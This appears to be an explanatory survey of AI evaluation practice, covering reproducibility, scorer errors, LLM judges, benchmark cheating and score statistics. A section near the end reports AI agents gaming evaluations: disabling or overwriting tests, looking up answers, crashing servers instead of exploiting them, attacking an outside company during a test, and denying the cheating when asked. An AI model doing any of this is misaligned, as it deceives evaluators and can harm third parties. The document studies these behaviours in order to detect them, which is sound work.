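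Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with six levels of resources, from the strict limits to no limits. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the model's score rose by 6 points. Up to three times the specified resources, the extra room mostly prevented crashes, and the score changed no more than chance would explain, because many of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6 percentage points, so the extra resources were helping agents solve tasks. On one statistical task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of software packages, which uses up all the memory under strict limits, while others write the mathematics themselves and need much less.

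Strict resource limits favor agents that write efficient code, while generous limits favor agents that can make use of powerful machines. Both abilities are reasonable to measure, but a leaderboard that mixes strict and generous limits doesn't compare agents on the same ability. Anthropic recommends specifying both a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher ceiling for each task, and advises readers to distrust differences of less than 3 points unless the set-ups match. The size of the effect varies by benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

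### Three ways to repeat a result

People who say that a result "reproduces" may mean that somebody reran the same code, rebuilt the test from its description, or tested the same claim on new items, and each of these checks catches different mistakes.

Shared evaluation software makes reruns much easier. AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot send items to models, handle errors and keep records, so evaluators don't have to write this code. Shared software still has to fit each new scaffold. When METR ran Claude Code and Codex in Inspect, its scoring code at first rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found the problem by reading the runs in which the new scaffolds did worse than expected.

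A rerun repeats any mistakes in the original code. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built their own harness and made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. For one benchmark, TAU-bench, they used a scaffold from the official code. After paying for the runs, they had a language model search the agents' logs and discovered that the scaffold showed the agent worked examples taken from the test itself. They discarded those results. Rerunning the official code would have reproduced the inflated scores.

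Kapoor and colleagues also checked whether more reasoning effort helps, using four pairs of settings for models from 2025. Accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. They overstate this in their abstract, where they write that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. For the Claude models, "high" meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result doesn't contradict the gains *Argo-Bench* found for newer models.

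Rebuilding a test shows which details its description left out. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the model S1.1-7B on AIME 2024 with two evaluation programs, keeping the other settings the same, and it scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Over three runs of 30 questions, the difference is four answers out of 90, so it may be chance. But a paper could easily present a gap of this size as progress. Another model scored 26.6% with both programs.

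Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested recently published methods for improving mathematical reasoning in small models, using one standard set-up and ten runs for each AIME test. The developers of Open-RS had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement over the model Open-RS started from. They also ran the models on AIME 2025 to test whether any gains held on new questions.

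| Method | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| LIMR | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| OpenThinker | +18.2 | +18.7 |

(The gains are in percentage points over each method's starting model.)

Open-RS1 failed when other people tested it under standard conditions. LIMR gained 10 points under those conditions but showed no gain on the new 2025 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older test. But the 2025 questions were also harder, and LIMR's starting model solved fewer than 9% of them, so the method may help only with easier problems. DeepScaleR and OpenThinker improved by about as much on both tests, which makes them the most credible of the five. All these models are small and date from early 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence about evaluation methods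 than about how today's leading models should be trained.

Independent runs sometimes produce matching results. Epoch AI reports that developers' GPQA-Diamond scores match those of outside evaluators, even though they all use different code. But when Epoch AI tests open models through outside hosts, it often has to try several set-ups before it gets close to a known score. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty connection, but it makes the eventual match weaker evidence that the known score was right, because the evaluator stops trying new set-ups once the scores agree.

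### When nobody can rerun the model

Many tests can't be rerun exactly because the evaluator could only access the model through a company's server. The company can retire the version she tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model with another under the same name without telling anyone, and that the same name can refer to copies compressed to different degrees. Interface changes can also prevent a rerun. When OpenAI removed one setting from two of its models, several of the team's scaffolds stopped working.

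The datasets and websites a test depends on can also change or disappear. HAL's team removed one CORE-Bench task because it needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. Tests on live websites may become harder as more sites add puzzles to block automated visitors, so a lower score next year might not mean the model is weaker.

Customers can sometimes check whether a closed service delivers the effort level they pay for. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes comparing answers at that level with answers at a lower one. If the paid level should score higher on a set of problems but doesn't, the provider may not be supplying it. The method works only with problems on which more effort helps, so the physics task in *HEP-Ex-Bench* couldn't be used to tell high effort from max.

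Once a model is no longer available, the best remaining evidence is a complete log of what it received and did. The International Network recommends keeping all inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the code. HAL published the logs of all its runs, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens of language model calls. Outsiders can use such logs to recalculate a score, look for crashes or leaked answers, and re-mark the model's answers with a better scoring rule.

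HAL's team did this kind of marking itself on CORE-Bench. It checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, found that the automatic scoring had rejected valid ones, and raised the score from 78% to 95%. The team describes correcting only this model's answers, so a fair comparison with other models should still use 78%. Someone with the logs could apply the same corrections to every model, including those no longer available.

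Logs can't show how a retired model would have answered a different prompt, or whether its score would have held on new items. HAL's team can still test Opus 4.5 on new items, because it held back a private set of other papers when it built CORE-Bench, which the team planned to use once an agent passed 80%. If a model's weights aren't public, outsiders need to run such tests before the developer withdraws it. Anyone with a copy of an open model and the original software can rerun it years later, and with software like Thinking Machines' on the same hardware, they should get the same output, word for word.

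## Scoring answers, and systems that exploit the scoring

When HAL's team rechecked Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench answers by hand, the model's score rose by 17 points because the automatic scoring had marked valid answers as wrong. Such errors are called false negatives, while wrong answers marked as correct are false positives. Model developers have good reason to look for false negatives, which lower their scores, but little reason to look for false positives.

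### How scorers work and how they err

The more forms a good answer can take, the more judgement the scorer needs.

| Scorer | How it works | A false negative | A false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Compares the whole answer with the key | "Thirty days", when the key has "30 days" | A lucky guess |
| Substring match | Looks for the key anywhere in the answer | "Thirty days" again | "Not 30 days", or a list of every possible period |
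| Unit tests | Run the model's code on chosen inputs | The tests need a function name that the task never mentioned, as in SWE-bench Verified | The code fails only in cases that nobody tested |
| Final-state check | Compares the database or files with the expected result | The agent finds a good solution that the key doesn't list | The expected result is "no change", and the agent did nothing |
| Rubric | Gives points for each item on a checklist | A good answer takes an approach that the checklist's author didn't foresee | The answer mentions every item but confuses them |
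| Human raters | Read the answer and mark it | A tired rater overlooks the last paragraph | A confident, well-written mistake convinces the rater |
| LLM judge | Reads the answer and marks it, usually with a rubric | The judge relies on its own wrong answer | The judge believes an agent that says it has finished |

Automatic scorers that don't use a language model are cheap to run and consistent, but someone has to foresee every acceptable answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that unstated assumptions about answer format lowered scores by 5.3%. The scoring for one set of mathematics problems, for example, required each answer to start with "Answer:".

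For code, somebody has to foresee the inputs instead. KernelBench has models write programs for graphics chips, runs each program on random data and compares the output with that of a correct program. It varied the numbers but not the size or arrangement of the data, so it passed programs that would fail on other sizes or arrangements. Random numbers can also fail to expose a wrong program. For example, the common function relu returns 0 for every negative number, so if all the test numbers are negative, a program that always outputs 0 will pass.

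### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Agents are harder to score than chatbots because they work in files, databases and websites, and can sometimes change what the scorer checks. Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 benchmarks that leading developers use or that had won conference awards. The checklist is based on two conditions, task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that a system can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that a system passes if and only if it has done the task. Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to find a contract's renewal date. If the date is in the file's name, the test lacks task validity, because the agent can answer without reading the contract. If the scorer accepts any reply that contains a date, the test lacks outcome validity, because a wrong date would pass.

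Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in how their makers reported results. The researchers then measured the effects of some of these faults in experiments.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some requests are impossible, and an agent passes them if it changes nothing | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
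| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests that score them | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Random tests vary only the numbers | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an LLM judge that nobody had validated | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

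The first two figures show how much an agent could gain from a fault, which doesn't mean that any real model gained that much. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are better evidence of distorted results because they come from programs and agents that researchers were evaluating. Still, the do-nothing agent beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35% on the same τ-bench tasks. Any benchmark maker could run a do-nothing agent before release. According to *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks*, researchers at UC Berkeley got near-perfect scores on eight leading agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

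The two kinds of validity overlap more than their definitions suggest. Zhu and colleagues use the do-nothing agent as an example of poor task validity in one place and poor outcome validity in another. The checklist is still useful because its questions are concrete. When the researchers applied it to CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, they noticed that agents succeeded at one kind of attack every time, which seemed suspicious. The agents could directly reach a server that they were supposed to reach through the website they were attacking. Blocking this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. A scoring rule had also raised scores by 32.5% because it checked only whether a command appeared in a database log, not whether the command had run.

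Some newer benchmarks follow the checklist from the start. One is *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results. A separate agent calculates each score on data that the tested agent can't reach, and another reads every run for signs of gaming.

### How often the verdicts are wrong

The checklist identifies faults that could distort a score, but finding out how many verdicts are wrong requires rereading the runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, July 2026) did this for four benchmarks of tool calling, in which an agent works through other software such as a booking system. Three experts reviewed the full records of 496 runs, spending about 11 minutes on each run, and disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts (18.5%).

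| Benchmark | Scorer | Runs | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Database and text checks | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Checks of function calls and of a simulated system's state | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 30.5% |

In one false negative, a user cancelled two flights and asked what the remaining ones would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the scorer checked for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In one false positive, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without arranging the returns. The scorer passed the run because it checked for an unchanged database.

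LiveMCPBench's judge also writes new marking criteria for every task each time the benchmark runs, although people had already written a list of steps for each task. Over 23 runs with the same model and tasks, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of this spread comes from the agent, which doesn't act the same way every time, but the audit can't show how much.

The audit used only one model per benchmark, so the error rates could be quite different for other models. Vaghasiya and colleagues also present their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, as a better alternative, which gives them an interest in finding faults in the others.

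### Correcting a score for the grader's mistakes

False negatives and false positives partly cancel out, so a score can be off by less than the error rate. The 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-Bench were eight false negatives and three false positives, so the score was too low by five runs out of 112, or 4.5 points.

The balance between the two depends on the model's ability. Suppose a grader passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 5% of correct ones.

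| Answers that are really correct | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 8% | 27% |
| 60% | 57% | 4% | 61% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 1% | 86.5% |

(All figures are shares of the whole test.)

The weakest model gains 7 points because many of its answers are wrong and the grader passes some of them, while the strongest loses 3.5. The gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 59.5. The middle model's score is nearly right, but on a test of 1,000 questions the grader would still misjudge 70 answers.

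Suppose the grader passes a share *a* of wrong answers and fails a share *b* of correct ones. If the true score is *t*, the reported score is *r* = *t*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *t*)*a*, so *t* = (*r* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*). The weakest model's true score is therefore (0.27 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 20%.

To estimate a grader's error rates, the evaluator needs people to mark a sample of the answers. Suppose the grader passes 700 answers out of 1,000, and experts recheck a random 100 of the passed answers and a random 100 of the failed ones. They find that 90 of the passed answers and 20 of the failed ones are correct. The evaluator can then estimate that 630 of the 700 passed answers and 60 of the 300 failed ones are correct, for a corrected score of 69%. The margin of error is about 5 points either way. If the evaluator had ignored the grader and had the experts mark 200 random answers, the margin would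 have been more than 6 points.

A grader's error rate on one model may not apply to another. On Tool-Veritas, experts reviewed 70 runs by each of six models. The grader made 19 mistakes in 420 verdicts, all false negatives, and they were spread unevenly across the models.

| Model | Passed by the grader | Passed by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
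| Kimi K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 41 |

The experts gave Sonnet 4.6 the same score as MiniMax-M3, and GPT-4o-mini the same score as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6. The grader passed four fewer runs for MiniMax-M3 than for Sonnet 4.6, and for GPT-4o-mini it passed four fewer than for GLM-5 and three fewer than for Kimi K2.6. Correcting every model by the average false-negative rate (19 of 365, or 5.2%) would give Sonnet 4.6 almost 70 passes, too many, and GPT-4o-mini 61, too few. A benchmark with 95.5% agreement between grader and experts can therefore still mislead a buyer choosing between two similar models.

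### LLM judges

LLM judges can score many open-ended answers, but they have biases that more answers won't average out. An evaluator can detect position bias by swapping the order of the answers and counting how many verdicts change. She can detect length bias by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's on pairs where the shorter answer is better. A judge with self-preference favours its own writing or that of closely related models, so she should also try judges from other developers. Models may also learn to write for AI graders. Mowshowitz's impression in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) is that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what such graders will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted.

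The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Some researchers instead compare the language model that scores the answers, called the judge, with other models. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), three other models agreed with the judge 98.1% of the time on average. This makes it unlikely that the judge's scores are peculiar to that model, but all four models could share a bias that the comparison can't detect.

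A judge's rate of agreement with human labels can also mislead. In a small pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a judge matched the human label for safety risk 72.2% of the time, but always answering "no risk" would have matched 79.6% of the labels. The judge found none of the 11 risky cases, even though its instructions included the expected behaviour for each item. One person wrote and labelled the items, so the labels may contain mistakes, but the example shows why an evaluator should report separately how often a judge misses risky cases and how often it flags safe ones. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of risk awareness in robots and similar systems, reports these rates separately. Two experts settled on a verdict for each sampled response, and on one part of the test the best judges passed only 5.9% of the responses that the experts had failed.

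A judge can also give accurate marks on average and still choose the wrong winner. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) had AI judges and people score research proposals on 20 questions. Some AI judges' scores were close to the human panel's average, but individual human reviewers matched the panel's ranking of the proposals more closely than any AI judge did.

### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are hard for any grader to score because nobody can look up which idea is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5.

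At first the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. After they discussed their disagreements one-on-one, agreement rose to 68% for judgements they reported strong confidence in. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, on which other researchers' scores matched the label an estimated 77% of the time.

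The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the scores of the other 18 could be explained by chance. That 60% is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 guessing models might well score close to it on 92 pairs. Better evidence is that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and improved by the same amount when it scored the proposals one at a time. In November 2026, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* and found two of them near chance and one below it. So models that do well on most other tests still can't replace experienced researchers on this task.

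Baig and colleagues identified two causes. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 points, and the models most sensitive to order tended to be the least accurate. The researchers had averaged over both orders, which removes a constant preference for the first proposal but doesn't make a model better at judging. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points, but the test used only 18 pairs, so the gain amounts to about three pairs.

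A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers who judged the proposals had too few resources to form a considered opinion. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussions. The labels may therefore reflect quick impressions, and a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong about which research would turn out better. But *TASTE* doesn't show that a model judges at least as well as expert reviewers, and someone would need evidence of that before replacing those reviewers with a model.

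### Raising the score without doing the task

A scorer's faults matter more when the system under test looks for them. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe what CAISI found when it searched its old run logs with an AI tool. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice, in a way that invalidates the measurement. They divide it into solution contamination, in which the model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies the scorer without doing what the evaluator intended.

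| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Looked up solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Found newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled the checks in tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended weakness | 4.8% |

These rates are low, but they are lower bounds on older runs, and a difference of 4.8 points could easily decide which of two models ranks higher. Cheating also penalises models that follow the spirit of the instructions. According to CAISI's *Background* to these findings, scores on some benchmarks fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosted the answers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common tests that were impossible to pass without cheating, and some leading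 models cheated in most cases.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, during a test (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

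*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. A difference as large as that between 0.8% and 62.8% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences mean little, since an agent that cheats one time in five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, already has a rate of 0.8%. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private, so outsiders can't check its verdicts. It also counts more behavior as cheating than CAISI does. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using, which is harmful but doesn't necessarily exploit a scorer. The rates apply only to these 25 scenarios, so a company can't treat them as the share of its own tasks on which an agent will cheat, especially if the agent can tell that it is being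 tested.

How often a model cheats can also depend on how clearly the instructions rule out cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that a chess game would test "your ability". The model used a chess program in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang then specified that "ability" meant the model's own reasoning. In five further games, the model didn't use the program, and lost.

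Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. CAISI's definition avoids this dispute because it depends on what the evaluator intended, not on what the model understood. That is the right approach for a capability test, since 19 wins with a chess program don't measure how well the model itself plays, whether or not it broke a rule. But Gray Swan's rates are supposed to describe how models tend to behave, so it matters a lot whether a model ignored a clear rule or misread a vague one.

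### What run logs add to the score

A score of 60% doesn't show whether the agent did the tasks, found the answers online or failed ten tasks because a server crashed, but the log of its actions usually does. Asking the agent is a poor substitute for reading the log. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

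Evaluators use language models to search logs, because there is too much text for people to read and spot checks will miss rare behaviour. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with model reviewers that flag too much, for example every internet search, and having people check what they flag. CAISI's reviewers became more reliable when it gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. It also combines the verdicts of several models, and uses cases where they disagree to find unclear rules.

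CAISI found from the logs that some of its own rules were at fault. It had never told models that they couldn't look up Cybench solutions. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up further details, although it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. It rewrote the rules, took its coding tests offline and limited its hacking tests to approved websites. It also advises evaluators to fail runs that break their rules, because otherwise a model can raise its score by ignoring them. However, real programmers and hackers use the internet, so a test without it may understate what a model can do.

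Automated log reading still misses a lot of cheating. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by Meta that uses 169 logs of AI agents doing research. Each log contains 264 commands on average, and typically only one is a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored an F1 of 64.88 out of 100 for identifying the cheating commands. F1 penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. All but one of the other models scored below 53. Meta's researchers had inserted the cheats in 128 of the logs, so the scores might be different for cheats that agents commit on their own. But if models miss this much, a low cheating rate from automated log reading could partly reflect undetected cheats.

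Alternatively, test designers can plan for cheating when they build the test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to tasks, designed so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This gives a reliable count without a human or an LLM judge, but only for the planted shortcuts. The detector would miss any other shortcut an agent found, so somebody also has to read the logs.

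## How uncertain a score is

Suppose two models answer the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. Model A gets 158 right (80%) and model B gets 166 (84%). Even if the answer key and marking are perfect, a buyer can't conclude that B is better, since its lead comes from only eight questions. Another set of questions, or a second attempt at the same ones, could easily produce a different gap.

### What the score estimates

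A score's uncertainty depends on the estimand, the exact quantity the evaluator wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two estimands. Benchmark accuracy is how often the model would answer the benchmark's 198 questions correctly, averaged over many attempts. Generalised accuracy is how often it would answer correctly across the much larger population of similar questions.

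Model A's benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy are both estimated at 80%, but the estimate of generalised accuracy is less certain. If A gave the same answers every time, the estimate of its benchmark accuracy would have no error. Its generalised accuracy would still be uncertain, because the test might happen to contain unusually easy questions.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) argues that a fixed set of questions is the right target only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important unsolved problems. Wang therefore considers it incorrect to base intervals on repeated runs alone, as in Terminal-Bench. Keller and colleagues' distinction suggests instead that such intervals suit claims about the tasks in Terminal-Bench and are too narrow only for claims about how well an agent handles command-line work in general, which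 is what most readers want to know.

Generalised accuracy also has a weakness, because the population of questions it refers to is usually hypothetical. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark makers draw their items at random from a defined set. An interval for generalised accuracy therefore applies to questions the same writers could just as easily have written, not to the questions a buyer's staff will ask.

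### The error of a single score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard formulas for measuring uncertainty in language model tests. Other sciences had used most of them for decades. The basic formula gives the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a score and the true value. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Model A got 80% of 198 questions right, so its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or 2.8 percentage points. Model B's is 2.6 points.

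A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so A's interval runs from about 74% to 86%. If the evaluator repeated the test many times with new questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain A's generalised accuracy.

The formula assumes that each question provides separate information. But in many tests, several questions share a source, such as a passage of text, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this. For every pair of questions from the same source, the evaluator subtracts the average score from each result and multiplies the two differences. She adds up these products, counting each pair twice, divides the sum by *n*², and adds the square of the ordinary standard error. The square root of this total is the clustered standard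 error.

If every source has *m* questions whose results correlate at *r*, the standard error is the ordinary one multiplied by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). Suppose the 198 questions came from 66 passages with three questions each. With a correlation of 0.5, A's standard error would rise from 2.8 to 4.0 points. With a perfect correlation it would be 4.9, the same as for 66 independent questions.

Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic models on three real tests.

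| Test | Questions | Sources | Clustered error divided by ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in several languages | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |

DROP's 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones because questions shared sources. Sharing sources had only a small effect on RACE-H. Since the effect varies between benchmarks, evaluators should calculate the clustered standard error rather than guess it.

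### Comparing two models

To compare A and B, the evaluator needs the standard error of the difference between their scores. If the models had answered different questions, she would combine their standard errors as √(2.8² + 2.6²), which gives 3.8 points. The interval for B's lead would run from about −4 to +12.

But A and B answered the same questions, and both probably found the same ones hard. She can therefore use a paired analysis, which subtracts A's result from B's on each question and calculates the standard error of the average difference. This equals √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B), where SE_A and SE_B are the models' separate standard errors and *r* is the correlation between their results. If *r* is 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.7 points and the interval narrows to between −1.4 and +9.4. The interval still includes zero, so the difference isn't significant at the 5%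 level. This is the usual standard, and it limits the chance of wrongly finding a difference between two equally good models to 5%.

The same conclusion follows from counting questions. With a correlation of about 0.5, the models might both be right on 147 questions and both wrong on 21, while only A is right on 11 and only B is right on 19. Only the 30 questions where one model is right and the other is wrong help show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of those questions would be like a coin toss, and 30 tosses split at least as unevenly as 19 to 11 about 20% of the time.

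Outsiders often can't do a paired analysis because developers publish only averages. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests, the paired error of the gap between two scores is close to the ordinary error of either score, as in this example (2.7 and 2.8). On those tests, outsiders can use the ordinary error to approximate the paired one. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so this approximation may not work for essays or conversations.

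An evaluator can also work out in advance how many questions she needs. Power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of questions is (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v*/*d*², where *d* is the gap she wants to detect and *v* is the variance of the difference on a single question. Here *v* is about 0.148 and *d* is 0.04, so she needs about 725 questions. If the two models answered different questions, each would need to answer about 1,440.

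With 198 questions, the chance of detecting a real four-point lead (the test's power) is only about 31%. When the lead was detected, its size would be exaggerated, because an observed gap has to exceed 5.4 points to be statistically significant.

(Miller's own example of this calculation has an arithmetic slip. It gives 969 questions for detecting a three-point gap, and advises that new tests have at least 1,000. With the stated correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance instead of cutting it by a third, and the answer is about 727.)

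### More answers to the same questions

An evaluator who can't get more questions can have each model answer the existing ones several times. A result varies partly because some questions are harder than others (the variance between questions) and partly because a model may answer the same question differently each time (the variance within questions). With *n* questions and *K* answers to each, the standard error for generalised accuracy is √((between + within/*K*)/*n*). The standard error for benchmark accuracy omits the variance between questions because the questions are fixed.

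For model A, the two variances add up to 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If 40% of each model's variance is within questions, the standard errors, in percentage points, would be as follows.

| Answers per question | A's score, these questions | A's score, similar questions | B's lead, these questions | B's lead, similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
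| 4 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

If the lead is still four points after two answers per question, B is significantly better on these questions (an interval of 0.6 to 7.4) but not on similar ones (−0.2 to 8.2). Both statements are correct, so a report that says only "significantly better" omits which questions the claim covers. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, points out that this can also happen with pairs of real models.

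Repeated answers reduce the uncertainty in the lead much more than in A's own score, because pairing has already removed most of the variation between questions. With ten answers per question, the power to detect a four-point lead rises from 31% to about 79%, nearly as high as with 725 questions answered once. This takes 1,980 answers from each model instead of 725, but avoids the need to write 527 new questions.

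Wang's measurements suggest that the 40% assumption is realistic. On MATH500, a mathematics test, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much to the gap's error as inconsistent answers did. The smallest gap an unpaired analysis could detect on HumanEval, a 164-question coding test, was about 11 points. Pairing and repeated answers together reduced this to 2–4 points. The benefit depends on the settings, though. On another coding test, the choice of questions contributed more than inconsistent answers at a temperature of 0.2 and less at 0.8.

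Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make a model's answers vary less. In Miller's example, a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run's score is then exactly as uncertain as before, and repeated answers can no longer reduce that uncertainty.

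### Small tests

The interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. With few results, the approximation can be poor. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. If it gets 19 right, the interval extends to 105%, an impossible score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports both problems on a real 20-question test of tool use.

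In simulations where each model's true accuracy was known, intervals based on 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, when they should have done so 95% of the time. The bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results, also did badly. For example, if a model answers all 20 questions correctly, every new sample will also be 100% correct, so the interval will have zero width.

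For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements for the normal approximation, both available in standard software. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that could plausibly have produced the observed score, calculating the standard error separately for each one. For a score of 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian interval treats all accuracies as equally likely at first, then updates on the results, and gives almost the same range. The choice of method matters less on larger tests. For model A, the Wilson interval is 73.7–84.8%, and the normal approximation gives 74.2–85.4%.

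The Bayesian approach can also give the probability that one model is better than another. Even without pairing, the probability that B is better than A is about 85%. If both cost the same, a buyer who has to choose today should take B, even though the difference isn't statistically significant.

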